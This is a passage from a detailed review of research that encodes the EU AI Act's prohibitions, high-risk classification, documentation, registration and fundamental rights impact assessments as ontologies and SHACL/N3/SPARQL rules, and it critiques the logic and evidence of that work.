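| (b) | Exploiting vulnerable people; distorted behaviour; severe harm | Yes |
| (c) | Social scoring from behaviour or personality data; unfavourable treatment | Yes |
| (d) | Profiling or personality assessment to predict criminal offences | No |
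| (e) | Web scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | No |
| (f) | Emotion recognition at a workplace or educational institution | No |
| (g) | Biometric categorisation to infer sensitive information | No |
| (h) | Real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | No |

A provider can answer the questions for points (d) to (h) from a description of the product and where it will be used. Points (a) to (c) depend on what happens to people afterwards, and the group argues that only a risk assessment can establish this. For point (a), someone has to work out whether the technique will impair people's decisions, what harm that will cause, how severe it will be and who will suffer it.

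Article 9 requires risk management only for high-risk systems. The provider of an ordinary sales chatbot may therefore have no risk assessment, and the rule cannot be applied without one.

Points (a) and (b) of the ban apply when distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect of the system. The group's rules treat it only as an effect, because providers rarely, if ever, state that they built a product to distort people's behaviour. This reading is sensible for files that providers write about themselves, but an investigator who finds an internal memo stating that objective would have to record it as an effect.

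One such reading can change which systems count as prohibited, as the pattern for point (g) shows. In her thesis, Golpayegani encoded point (g) as profiling with special category data for any purpose. Health data belong to that category, so a hospital tool that profiles patients to predict complications would have counted as prohibited. The pattern in the later paper covers only biometric categorisation for inferring sensitive information, which is much closer to the law.

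### A chatbot that poses as a friend

Golpayegani and colleagues tested the rule for point (a) on a chatbot that impersonates a victim's friend to defraud the victim, an example from the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. They described the example in RDF and gave each relevant entry a label from VAIR or DPV.

| Element of the rule | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Impersonation |
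| AI subject | The chatbot's user, a natural person |
| Impaired decision making | The victim is tricked into transferring money |
| Harm | Financial loss |
| Severity | Extremely high |
| Person harmed | The same user |

The SHACL version of the rule is again written inside out. In the abridged version below, "ex:HarmfulRisk" stands for a nested shape that follows the chain from the risk to its consequence, impact, severity and victim.

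```
ex:Art5-1-a
    sh:targetClass  airo:AISystem ;
    sh:message      "Prohibited: Article 5(1)(a)" ;
    sh:not [ sh:and (
        [ sh:path airo:hasCapability ; sh:class vair:DeceptiveTechnique ]
        [ sh:path airo:hasAISubject ;
          sh:or ( [ sh:class vair:Group ] [ sh:class vair:NaturalPerson ] ) ]
        [ sh:path airo:hasRisk ;       sh:node ex:HarmfulRisk ]
    ) ] .
```

The nested part is several layers deep when written out in full, and the group found it hard to read and potentially slow to run, so they also wrote the rule in Notation3 (N3), which extends RDF with if-then rules. N3 is a draft from a W3C community group, whereas SHACL is an official W3C recommendation.

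```
{
  ?s  airo:hasCapability   ?c .   ?c  a  vair:DeceptiveTechnique .
  ?s  airo:hasAISubject    ?p .   ?p  a  vair:NaturalPerson .
  ?s  airo:hasRisk         ?r .
  ?r  airo:hasConsequence  ?q .   ?q  a  vair:ImpairedDecisionMaking .
  ?q  airo:hasImpact       ?i .   ?i  a  vair:Harm .
  ?i  airo:hasSeverity     risk:ExtremelyHighSeverity .
  ?i  airo:hasImpactOnStakeholder  ?v .   ?v  a  vair:NaturalPerson .
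}
=> { ?s  a  ex:Prohibited-5-1-a . } .
```

As in a SPARQL query, the question marks introduce blanks, and "a" is short for "rdf:type". If the software can fill every blank in the upper part from the data, it adds the statement in the last line. It can do this for the chatbot, because the capability is impersonation, the consequence is the transfer of money, the impact is the financial loss, and so on. The chatbot is therefore prohibited under point (a).

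The group made most of the legal judgements before either rule ran. It had labelled impersonation as a deceptive technique, the transfer as impaired decision making, and the loss as a harm of extremely high severity. The rule only checks that all the labels are present and belong to one chain. This check can still help an authority sort through thousands of files, or show a provider which elements of the ban its own records establish. But fraudsters will not describe their chatbots this way, so in a case like this an investigator would probably have to write the description.

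Article 5 refers to "significant harm", the group's table to severe harm, and both versions of the rule to extremely high severity. A loss that an assessor rates as "high" therefore doesn't match the rule, although a court might well call it significant. In her thesis, Golpayegani left severity out because there was no threshold for it. The rule now has one, but the group chose it. The rule also has no condition for likelihood, though the ban requires that the system causes the harm or is reasonably likely to.

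### Testing the printed shapes against the SHACL specification

Both printed shapes, for point 6(e) and for Article 5(1)(a), rely on class conditions such as "sh:class vair:Profiling". W3C's SHACL specification applies such a condition to each recorded value, so if a description contains several capabilities, all of them must belong to the class. A description with no capabilities also meets the condition, because there is no value to test. Neither shape uses "sh:minCount" to require at least one value.

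By these definitions, the two versions of the rule for Article 5(1)(a) give different results as soon as the description of the chatbot changes:

| Description | SHACL shape | N3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot as the group described it | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| "This is an AI system" and nothing else | Prohibited | No match |
| The chatbot, with translation as a second capability | No match | Prohibited |
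| The chatbot, with a second, unrelated risk | No match | Prohibited |
| The chatbot, with no risk recorded | Prohibited | No match |
| The chatbot, with the severity left out | No match | No match |

An empty description passes every inner test, so the "sh:not" reports a prohibited system. Adding a harmless capability such as translation has the reverse effect. Translation isn't a deceptive technique, so the inner test fails and the system isn't reported as prohibited. The fourth row is probably the most serious problem in practice, because a thorough provider will record many risks, and a single one that doesn't involve impaired decisions is enough to stop the rule from detecting the one that does.

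The shape for point 6(e) has the same two problems. It classifies an empty description as high-risk, and it misses CaseScout if the tool can both profile suspects and match faces.

SHACL can express what the group presumably meant. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core*, the specification for the language's newer version, describes a condition that at least one value must meet:

```
[ sh:path  airo:hasCapability ;
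  sh:qualifiedValueShape  [ sh:class vair:DeceptiveTechnique ] ;
  sh:qualifiedMinCount    1 ]
```

Version 1.2 also has a shorthand for this, `sh:someValue`. If the same change were made at every level of the nested part, the SHACL shape would give the same result as the N3 rule in all six rows. Adding only a minimum count would stop the false alarm for an empty description, but the shape would still miss the chatbot that can translate.

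A weakness of N3 is that it needs an extra rule to link students to natural persons when the chatbot's description identifies its user only as a student. SHACL can follow that link without an extra rule if the data include VAIR's hierarchy. In the last row of the table, both versions return no match for a system that may well be illegal, because someone left a field blank. A safer program would first check that the description is complete and return "not enough information" if it isn't.

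Golpayegani tested each of her Annex III shapes on two invented descriptions, one that met the conditions and one that didn't. These tests can easily miss both problems if the descriptions are complete and have one value per concept. The web form may also hide the problems, since it prompts users to answer each question. The problems matter more when software checks detailed files from many providers, which is the use the group has in mind. The group's full sets of shapes are on GitHub and may differ from the printed ones.

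The printed description of the chatbot also contains a smaller error. It links the chatbot to one name for its purpose but then defines a slightly different name, without the word "in", and software treats the two names as unrelated. The error does no harm here, because the rule for point (a) accepts any purpose, but a rule that tested the purpose would not match.

### Exceptions to the bans

*AI Act Prohibitions Checker* (Hmiddou, Suleyman and Bakhshandeh, 2026), which presents a prototype from a hackathon at the University of Bologna, describes Article 5 as dense because it mixes prohibitions with exceptions, conditions and safeguards. Of the eight original bans, those in points (d), (f), (g) and (h) have exceptions. Golpayegani and colleagues left the exceptions for future work and noted that a system covered by one is usually high-risk.

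For example, point (f) of Article 5 bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The pattern for this point accepts any purpose, so it also matches a system that a school uses for therapy.

Crime prediction is harder, because the word "solely" separates a banned system from a high-risk one. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, point (d) bans crime predictions about a person only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Annex III lists predictions that do not rest solely on profiling as high-risk. The group's pattern for the ban requires profiling but has no condition for "solely", so the patterns will mark a police tool that combines profiling with verified facts about a suspect as both prohibited and high-risk. The group proposes that a prohibition should take precedence, so the tool would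 be classified as prohibited.

That leaves point (e), on scraping facial images, as the only ban that needs neither a risk assessment nor an exception. The Act bans only *untargeted* scraping, but the pattern omits that word too. A programmer could add both words as conditions, but someone would then have to decide, for each system, whether its scraping is targeted or how much its predictions depend on profiling.

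### The Article 6(3) exemptions

Annex III has its own way out. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
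- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

With the exclusion of systems that profile people, the logic fits on one line:

$$\text{HighRisk} = \text{Listed} \wedge (\text{Profiling} \vee \neg\,\text{Exempt})$$

"Listed" means the system matches an entry in Annex III, and "Exempt" means it meets the conditions above. A system is high-risk if it is listed and either profiles people or isn't exempt.

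Golpayegani's shapes cover only "Listed". This makes no difference for point 6(e), because every system under that point profiles people and so can never be exempt. It matters a great deal for hiring tools, because some of them are exempt. The Commission's example is a tool that organises CVs in a database. The shape will still class this tool as high-risk if its provider records the purpose as analysing job applications.

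The formula would be easy to encode, but someone would still have to supply the value of "Exempt". Almost any vendor can describe its product as preparation for a human decision. A tool that ranks job candidates, for example, prepares the recruiter's choice. The tool is high-risk if it materially influences that choice, which depends on how recruiters use it, and none of the five concepts captures that use.

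Software can at least treat a listed system as high-risk by default until the provider has recorded which exemption applies, why, who decided it and when. It can also reject the exemption automatically if the capability is profiling. The provider must document its assessment anyway, so recording these details would add little work.

### Relying on the provider's stated purpose

The German Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* calls the intended purpose a decisive factor in classification. The Act defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies, and the provider has an interest in how the system is classified. A firm may sell an "office assistant" knowing that its customers use it to rank job applicants.

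According to *EU's draft high-risk AI guidelines*, a ChatGPT-written summary from p4sc4l, the Commission's draft guidelines base a system's intended purpose on everything the provider says about it, including instructions, contracts, advertising and examples. A provider that advertises a product for hiring can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a clause that rules out high-risk uses. Having a human in the loop doesn't change the classification either. If several modules together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system.

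These principles would change how people fill in the data more than they would change the rules. An office assistant's purpose would no longer be just the one copied from the manual. An inspector who found advertisements promoting the assistant for hiring could add recruitment as a second purpose. A shape written like the one for point 6(e) requires every purpose to match, so the addition would have no effect while the provider's harmless purpose remained in the file. It would change the result if the condition required at least one match.

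Checking modules separately can miss that they belong to a high-risk system. For example, one module could collect CVs, another score them and a third draft rejections. If each has its own file describing only that module's purpose, the software may report no match for two of the three. The files would need to link the modules, and someone would have to decide where the system begins and ends.

The Commission published guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the guidelines resolve several ambiguities legal scholars had raised, but don't necessarily make it simpler to decide whether a given system is prohibited. The Act originally required guidance on high-risk classification, with a comprehensive list of examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft in July. Even a final version would not bind the courts,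 since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### How often the rules give the right answer

Measuring accuracy would require a set of systems whose correct classification is known. Because Golpayegani's invented test cases rest on the same reading of the Act as the rules, they show only that the code responds to the inputs she expected.

She also compared her approach with four other classifiers. Three were online questionnaires from the Future of Life Institute, the company Holistic AI and the EU-backed EIT community, and the fourth was a 20-question decision tree by Hanif and colleagues. She looked at which parts of the Act each one covers, whether its code is open and whether users must provide personal information, but gave no accuracy figures. She criticises the three questionnaires for repeating the text of the Act without breaking it down into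 finer concepts. This does make them less convenient, but quoting the Act exactly avoids errors like the missing "solely".

Golpayegani cites Bogucka and colleagues as outside support for the five concepts. They used the concepts in an impact assessment template that they developed with AI practitioners and compliance experts. This suggests that people find the concepts a workable way to describe how a system is used, but it is little evidence of whether people would choose the same values for the same system, or whether the rules would then classify it correctly.

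The Trinity project could help to answer both questions. It aims to annotate the examples from the Commission's two sets of guidelines with the group's concepts and publish them as linked data. Unlike most test cases of this kind, these would have an official answer. Researchers could ask people who haven't seen the Commission's answers to annotate the bare descriptions with the same concepts, then run the rules on the results. The vocabulary would need work if two people described the same system differently, and the rule would be at fault if they agreed but the classification was still wrong.

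The same test could cover language models, which Golpayegani and colleagues suggest using with ontologies to annotate large numbers of systems, provided there are safeguards against hallucination. A model that reads a product's website might find purposes that the provider left out of its file, but it could also add a plausible deployer or capability that the source never mentions, and the rules would not detect the error.

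Golpayegani and colleagues present the rules as a supporting tool that doesn't replace legal expertise. One author annotated the prohibitions and discussed the results with the other two, and they want lawyers and policymakers to check their interpretation. They think the conditions on harm depend especially on legal and technical judgement. If a provider's system matches a rule, the provider therefore has good reason to take that specific provision to a lawyer. Finding no match doesn't show that legal advice is unnecessary, at least until the rules include the exceptions and can distinguish a harmless system from an incomplete file.

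## Can the required documents and assessments be produced and checked from the same data?

The provider of a high-risk AI system has to describe it several times. AIEduX, the fictional provider of Proctify, would state the tool's intended purpose in its technical documentation, in its instructions to the university and in an EU database. A public university would state it again in its impact assessment. If the purpose changes, somebody has to correct every copy. The Dublin group proposes storing such facts once, using terms from AIRO and VAIR, and generating the documents from them.

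### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system reaches the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents in nine points:

1. a general description of the system
2. how the provider developed it
3. how it works and how people monitor and control it
4. why the performance metrics are appropriate
5. the risk management system
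6. changes over the system's lifetime
7. the technical standards applied
8. the EU declaration of conformity
9. the plan for monitoring the system after its sale

Software can supply some of this more easily than the rest:

| Kind of content | Examples | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Purpose, provider, version, hardware | Copy them from the data |
| Lists | Risks, changes, standards | Compile them and compare them with other documents |
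| Explanations | Design choices, choice of metrics | Insert text that a person has written |
| Separate documents | Declaration of conformity | Link to them |

To find out what a complete file would contain, Golpayegani split an earlier draft of the annex into individual items. Using ISO standards, Golpayegani expanded one short line, which calls for a detailed description of the risk management system, into more than fifty entries, from the names of the people responsible to the results of audits. AIRO and VAIR cover only some of these entries, because Golpayegani left organisational processes out of the ontologies.

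For the part they do cover, she wrote SPARQL queries that retrieve the information from a system's description. This one collects the purpose and context of use. A semicolon means the next line has the same subject.

```
SELECT ?system ?domain ?purpose ?capability ?deployer ?subject
WHERE {
  ?system  a                           airo:AISystem ;
           airo:isAppliedWithinDomain  ?domain ;
           airo:hasPurpose             ?purpose ;
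           airo:hasCapability          ?capability ;
           airo:isDeployedBy           ?deployer ;
           airo:hasAISubject           ?subject .
}
```

Two more lines, for the provider and the version, would complete the first item of Annex IV.

The query returns six rows instead of one for Golpayegani's published description of Proctify, because the description lists three purposes and two kinds of people affected (students and other occupants of the room), and SPARQL returns every combination. A program that writes the document therefore has to merge the rows. A missing fact causes more trouble. If AIEduX has not recorded a deployer, perhaps because it has not yet sold the tool, the pattern does not match and Proctify is left out of the results. SPARQL's OPTIONAL keyword keeps Proctify in the results and leaves an empty cell for someone to fill.

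A second type of query, ASK, returns only true or false. Golpayegani's example tests whether any logging measure addresses harm to the right to non-discrimination. It follows the chain from the system to the risk, the consequence and the impact, and matches a measure attached to any of the last three. One match makes the answer "true", even if a system has ten such impacts and logging covers only one. In a database of many systems, "true" means only that at least one of them has such a measure. An auditor who wants to know which impacts lack a measure needs a query that lists them.

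The data can also include information from documents that other companies maintain. Golpayegani wrote a short script that follows a link in a system's description to its model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and reads the model's licence there. A provider that builds on another developer's model would not have to copy such details by hand.

With the file in this form, software can check that entries are present and consistent with one another. If every test result and model version has a date, a query can list the results that are older than the current model. This is useful because people easily forget to repeat a test after retraining. The software can't determine whether the provider chose sensible tests or reported the results honestly. For the fourth point of Annex IV, it can confirm that a justification of the metrics exists, but a person has to read and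 assess it.

### AI Cards

Technical documentation is long and partly confidential, so a provider can't simply hand it to every customer. *AI Cards* proposes a one-page visual summary of a particular use of an AI system, and machine-readable data that software can use to generate the page. The page's nine sections cover general information, intended use, components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and compliance.

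The section on human involvement is detailed for a summary. For both users and people affected, it records whether the provider intended them to be involved, whether they actively interact with the system and know about it, and what control they have over its output. For example, a student who sits an exam with Proctify is an intended and active subject, while a flatmate who walks past the webcam is an unintended and passive one.

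The risk section is much less detailed. It summarises likelihood, severity and remaining risk for four areas (health and safety, fundamental rights, society and the environment) and shows which types of control exist. In Golpayegani's example, AIEduX has found more false alarms for students who wear glasses and more errors for students whose disabilities affect their facial behaviour, in addition to the problem with darker skin. A university would need more information than the summary provides to learn which students to protect.

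The page and the data come from the same source, so they agree as long as somebody regenerates the page after each change. The data can still be wrong. For example, one triple in Proctify's data records that the tool complies with the GDPR. The card can display this claim in the same way as the version number, although establishing compliance could take a lawyer weeks.

### The user study

Golpayegani tested the cards with an anonymous survey that 50 people completed. Of these, 23 were students on a data governance course at Dublin City University, about 30% of whom also held notable positions in public bodies, companies or NGOs. Another 18 were members of the ADAPT Centre, where she developed the cards, and 9 came from industry, policy and standardisation. The respondents saw the Proctify card, and some attended a session that introduced the idea.

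The visual card was useful or very useful in the eyes of 86% of participants. They also completed the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard questionnaire of ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements are favourable, such as "easy to use", and five are unfavourable. The score runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5 \times (20 + \text{favourable} - \text{unfavourable})$$

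The mean usability score was 62.95, calculated from average totals of 18.44 for the favourable statements and 13.26 for the unfavourable ones. The median was 61.25. Golpayegani considers this fairly good for a static page, though usability researchers usually put the average across products at about 68. The worst results concerned expertise. Participants tended to agree that people would need a technical person's help (3.46) and that they themselves would have much to learn first (3.2).

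Nobody in the study had to fill in a card or use one for a compliance task. Golpayegani did not assess the effort of filling in cards because queries generate them, but somebody must enter the data that the queries retrieve. The nine participants from industry, policy and standardisation were closest to the people who would do this work, but the published score combines their answers with those of the students and academics. The study is decent evidence that people like the idea of a summary, but weak evidence that a provider could produce one with little effort or that an authority would make better decisions with it.

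The written comments are more informative than the score. Some participants asked for specific changes, and Golpayegani made several of them, such as adding the legal basis for processing data and the system's number in the EU database. Other objections went deeper:

- A researcher at an EU institution pointed out that the card does not show whether the listed measures are relevant or effective.
- One participant thought that risk management consists of processes, into which a high-level picture gives no practical insight.
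- A technology ethicist observed that the cards presuppose that people can already identify all the main uses and impacts.
- Another participant warned that developers could easily hide a problem if nobody audited their claims.
- The same participant worried about names that each provider invents, because anyone searching many systems would have to learn each provider's terms.

The last objection applies to the Proctify example, because its published data uses AIEduX's own names for the capability, the risk and the control.

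The participants also disagreed about what a card is for. One wanted an overall traffic-light rating, and another wanted less of a checklist and more room for descriptive analysis. Golpayegani kept the summary and treated requests for more detail as requirements for the ontologies.

### AICat and the EU database

Some of the same facts also belong in the public EU database under Article 71. Article 49 divides the duty to register as follows:

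- The provider of a high-risk system under Annex III registers itself and the system before selling it or putting it into service.
- A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt under Article 6(3) must register it too.
- Deployers that are public authorities, or that act on their behalf, register their use of a high-risk system. Private deployers generally don't have to.
- Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers, and those for law enforcement, migration and border control into a non-public part of the database.

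The 2026 amendment still requires providers to register exempt systems, but with a shorter form. According to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), registering these systems is crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate. Authorities can also request the provider's reasons for the exemption.

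The Act requires the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. Golpayegani proposes AICat, a catalogue format that extends the Data Catalog Vocabulary (DCAT), W3C's standard for describing collections of datasets. European open data portals already use a version of DCAT. AICat lets a catalogue include AI systems and models as well, and links each system to the models and datasets it contains. Each system's entry has fields for its name, provider, deployer, intended purpose, market status and countries of sale. The intended purpose is written as a use policy that lists permitted and excluded uses.

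With entries in this form, a journalist could search for every hiring tool on sale in Italy, or an authority could find every system that contains a certain model. If someone discovered a fault in that model, the authority would know which providers to contact.

AICat deliberately omits anything that needs a description, such as the system's logic or the findings of an impact assessment. This keeps the format simple, but Annex VIII, which lists the contents of the database, requires public deployers to enter a summary of those findings. A complete database would therefore need fields that AICat lacks. Golpayegani did not specify which fields are mandatory, because there was no official guidance. A sample shape, which requires every system to have at least one provider, shows how a field could be made mandatory.

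The Commission may prefer another format. Golpayegani points to MLDCAT-AP, which also builds on DCAT and is supported by the Commission's programme for interoperable data. It can describe risks, which AICat currently doesn't do, but would need to be extended to cover AI systems. She suggests combining the two.

Her examples show why comparing documents is useful. The data for Proctify's card give 11 September 2023 as the date of version 1.0.2. But the sample AICat catalogue gives 15 February 2024, five months later, as the date AIEduX released the model that the card lists for that version. The mismatch is harmless in an invented example, but for a real product it could mean that the provider had replaced the model without updating the description, or that someone had typed the wrong date. A query can find the discrepancy if both files use the same identifier for the model, but a person has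 to find the cause.

Checking the database's entries will not reveal providers that never registered. To find them, an authority would have to compare the database with other records, such as the impact assessments in which deployers name the systems they use.

### The six points of Article 27

The deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment and knows things the provider can't, such as who will use the system and what happens to people after a decision. In *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Rintamäki and Pandit (2024) translated the six points of Article 27(1) into terms mostly from DPV. The last column of the table applies the points to the invented North Bank, which in this example plans to use a credit-scoring tool.

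| Point | What the deployer must describe | Main terms in the ontology | North Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its processes for using the system in line with the intended purpose | AI process, intended purpose | A loan officer sees a score before deciding |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Duration, frequency, intended use | Daily for two years |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Data or AI subject, likelihood, impact | Applicants and their families |
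| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them | Risk, harm | Refusing a loan to someone who could repay it |
| (e) | How it will implement human oversight | Human involvement, instructions for use | The officer can overrule the score |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Mitigation measure, incident procedures | A second officer reviews complaints |

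Point (c) exposed a gap in DPV, which defines a "data subject" as a person whose data an organisation processes. This leaves out people such as the children of a refused applicant, who may lose a home without appearing in the bank's data. Rintamäki and Pandit therefore suggest either widening that term or creating a broader one, "human subject", to cover everyone affected.

They also distinguish intended purpose from intended use. A provider may sell a tool for assessing creditworthiness, and North Bank may use it for mortgages in one department and overdrafts in another. The purpose is the same, but the people affected and the possible harm differ, so the bank can't safely copy one department's assessment for the other.

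The six points are only one part of the ontology, which has six groups of concepts:

- Metadata record who made the assessment, when, and what has changed since.
- Necessity records whether the deployer has to make an assessment at all.
- Inputs are the information under points (a) to (f), plus any earlier assessments that the deployer reuses.
- Outcomes record the result.
- Notifications record whether the deployer has informed the authority, still has to, or is exempt.
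- Tools record any questionnaire or software that the deployer used.

Rintamäki and Pandit present four outcomes as possible under Article 27: unacceptable risk, high remaining risk that rules out going ahead, acceptable remaining risk, and risk that the deployer has mitigated. The article itself contains no such scale. It requires an assessment and a notification, but does not define when a risk becomes unacceptable, so a deployer that selects "acceptable" applies its own standard. A single status can also hide differences between rights, for example if the bank has dealt with a privacy problem but not with unfair refusals. Rintamäki and Pandit propose separate terms for the impact on each right, which would help.

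A SHACL shape could check that all six points have an entry. Other checks could compare the entries. For example, if point (d) mentions harm to guarantors, point (c) should list guarantors, and every risk under (d) should have a response under (f). The oversight measures under (e) should also match those in the provider's instructions, and software can check this if both parties use the same terms. A bank would still pass all these checks if it had overlooked the applicants' families, or if its loan officers had no time to question a score.

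Rintamäki and Pandit did not model an actual assessment with the ontology. They left a prototype and experiments with organisations, auditors and authorities for future work, so the ontology has been tested less than AIRO.

### Reusing a data protection impact assessment

Many deployers will already have done part of the fundamental rights assessment in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The GDPR requires an organisation to make a DPIA before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) cites earlier work by the same group, which found that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act require a DPIA and that the other three may require one, depending on the circumstances. Under Article 27(4) of the Act, the fundamental rights assessment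 complements the DPIA where the DPIA already meets one of the obligations for that assessment.

Pandit and Rintamäki propose a tool with five stages:

1. Decide whether the deployer needs a fundamental rights assessment, based on its role, the system's classification and any exceptions.
2. Import what is useful from an existing DPIA. This stage is optional.
3. Gather the remaining information, including who is affected, how well the system performs, how far the deployer can control it, and what could go wrong.
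4. Work out which rights each consequence affects and in what way. A right can be limited, denied or violated, for instance.
5. Prepare the notification to the authority or send it.

Each stage could be carried out with anything from a plain form to full automation. The example given for the fourth stage is an automated passport gate that fails to recognise some travellers because of racial or other biological features. This immediately excludes them from the service and perhaps distresses them. If they have no alternative, it can also limit their freedom of movement and right to non-discrimination, and can become a violation of these rights if nobody resolves the problem. The remedy is to reduce the errors and provide an officer who can check passports by hand.

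Both assessments describe purposes, data, people, operations, and technical and organisational measures. Only the DPIA covers the legal basis for processing personal data, and only the AI Act adds non-personal data, the system's origin and planned changes to it. Pandit and Rintamäki have compared the requirements in outline and leave a detailed mapping for later.

Importing the risks needs more care than importing the description. A DPIA commonly starts from events such as unauthorised access to data or data loss. North Bank's DPIA might therefore examine at length how a hacker could steal applicants' files and mention unfair refusals only in passing. A thorough DPIA would include both, because the GDPR covers risks to all rights and freedoms. But if a tool imports a narrow DPIA, the resulting form will look nearly finished even though it omits the main harm, unfair refusals.

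The first stage can fail in a different way, because it depends on classifying the system correctly. Pandit and Rintamäki suggest using existing classification rules, such as the Dublin group's, which can return a wrong answer when a description is incomplete or lists several purposes. An incorrect "no" would end the process before anyone had considered any rights.

Practitioners have started to combine the two assessments without ontologies. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, an ordinary 64-page document from a Catalan network of data protection officers, opens with a joint description of the data, the operations, the AI system and the organisations involved. This is the same overlap that Pandit and Rintamäki found. A structured version would be more useful mainly when a fact changes, because the tool could show which answers depend on it.

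### The official questionnaire

Article 27(5) requires the AI Office, the Commission's body for implementing the Act, to develop a template for a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool". By early December 2026 it had published a draft questionnaire but not the tool. The draft appeared on 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it.

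The AI Office is also looking for deployers to test the draft on their own systems. After adopting the final template, the Commission will turn it into an automated tool on its AI Act information platform. When the duty begins in December 2027, deployers will have to use the template and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

The Commission describes the future tool as a way to fill in the template easily. This is close to the most manual kind of tool that Pandit and Rintamäki imagined. It also limits what an ontology can do for a deployer, because even a bank with perfect RDF data will still have to submit the official template. The data would save work if the tool could import them, or if someone published a mapping between the template's questions and DPV. If the tool could export the answers as structured data, an authority could search thousands of assessments for, say,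 credit-scoring tools that lack a complaints procedure.

*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that deployers can already use to rate four risk indicators for each right affected.

### Whether an impact assessment can be a form

One objection to all these tools is that the value of an impact assessment lies in the discussion. People who know the system, the law and the lives of those affected are supposed to debate whether to use the system, and perhaps change the plan. A compliance officer could fill in the same fields alone, without that discussion, and the resulting file would have the same structure.

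In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) explains that the European Parliament secured the FRIA because the Commission's proposal had emphasised fundamental rights without building them properly into its risk model. The FRIA draws on human rights impact assessments, which companies have carried out to identify and address harm to people's rights from projects such as a mine in Eritrea. Mantelero calls the design of models for assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act, because there is little experience with such assessments for AI and little debate about method.

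This is a serious problem for an ontology. Rintamäki and Pandit can provide a field for the severity of a harm, but that does not help a bank decide how severe an unfair refusal is. Two banks could enter different levels for identical tools, and both files would be complete and consistent.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments. A tool that follows the six points exactly won't make deployers consult anyone if the law doesn't oblige them to.

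In Mantelero's view, a good template structures the judgement of people who understand the case. His article sets out the building blocks of a model template, and he argues that the assessment must follow the methods of risk management and fit in with the other assessments that AI companies must make. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial note of advice for EU-funded researchers, includes a section on the role of participation.

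The quality of a template's structure depends partly on how it combines ratings. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers, apparently the one in Mantelero's note. The method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. If a tool causes level 4 harm to one right and level 1 harm to four others, the average is 1.6, which looks mild even though one group of people may suffer badly. An ontology can store the five ratings separately so that a program can flag the highest, though a careless programmer could still average them.

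Pandit and Rintamäki's strongest reply to the objection is that their tool can present questions for people to answer. It could save a bank from retyping its purposes and data sources, leaving the assessment meeting free to deal with harm. This seems right for points (a), (b) and (e), where most of the answers are facts about the bank's own plans. It is less convincing for point (d) if the tool infers the harms. Pandit and Rintamäki's list of consequences includes exclusion, delay, loss of opportunity, and physical and psychological effects, but not financial loss. Customers who are charged too much for a loan because of a faulty score fit none of these categories well, though a loan officer or debt adviser would probably think of them at once.

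Rintamäki and Pandit's metadata can record everyone who contributed to an assessment and a log of changes, so the data can preserve some evidence of a discussion. An authority could search for assessments to which nobody outside the deployer contributed, or compare the first version with the last. A long list of contributors doesn't prove that anyone listened to them, and a sound first draft may need few changes. But if a bank consulted a dozen people and the risks and measures in its assessment never changed, an inspector has good reason to contact some of those people.

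## How can the Act's requirements be linked to technical standards?

A shape can confirm that AIEduX has recorded test results for Proctify, but the Act doesn't specify which tests the company should have run. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards. The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out how to meet them.

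### The presumption of conformity

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's FAQ on standards, this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that believes the system breaks the law. Providers can choose not to follow the standard, but they must then demonstrate compliance another way.

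The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the cited standard covers. If AIEduX follows a cited standard on logging, it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements on logging but not those on data quality. Each cited standard includes an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses, so an official mapping will already exist for these standards, though only as a table in a document.

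The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard falls short of the law. A database that records "conforms to standard X" therefore also needs to record the citation's dates and any restrictions.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards

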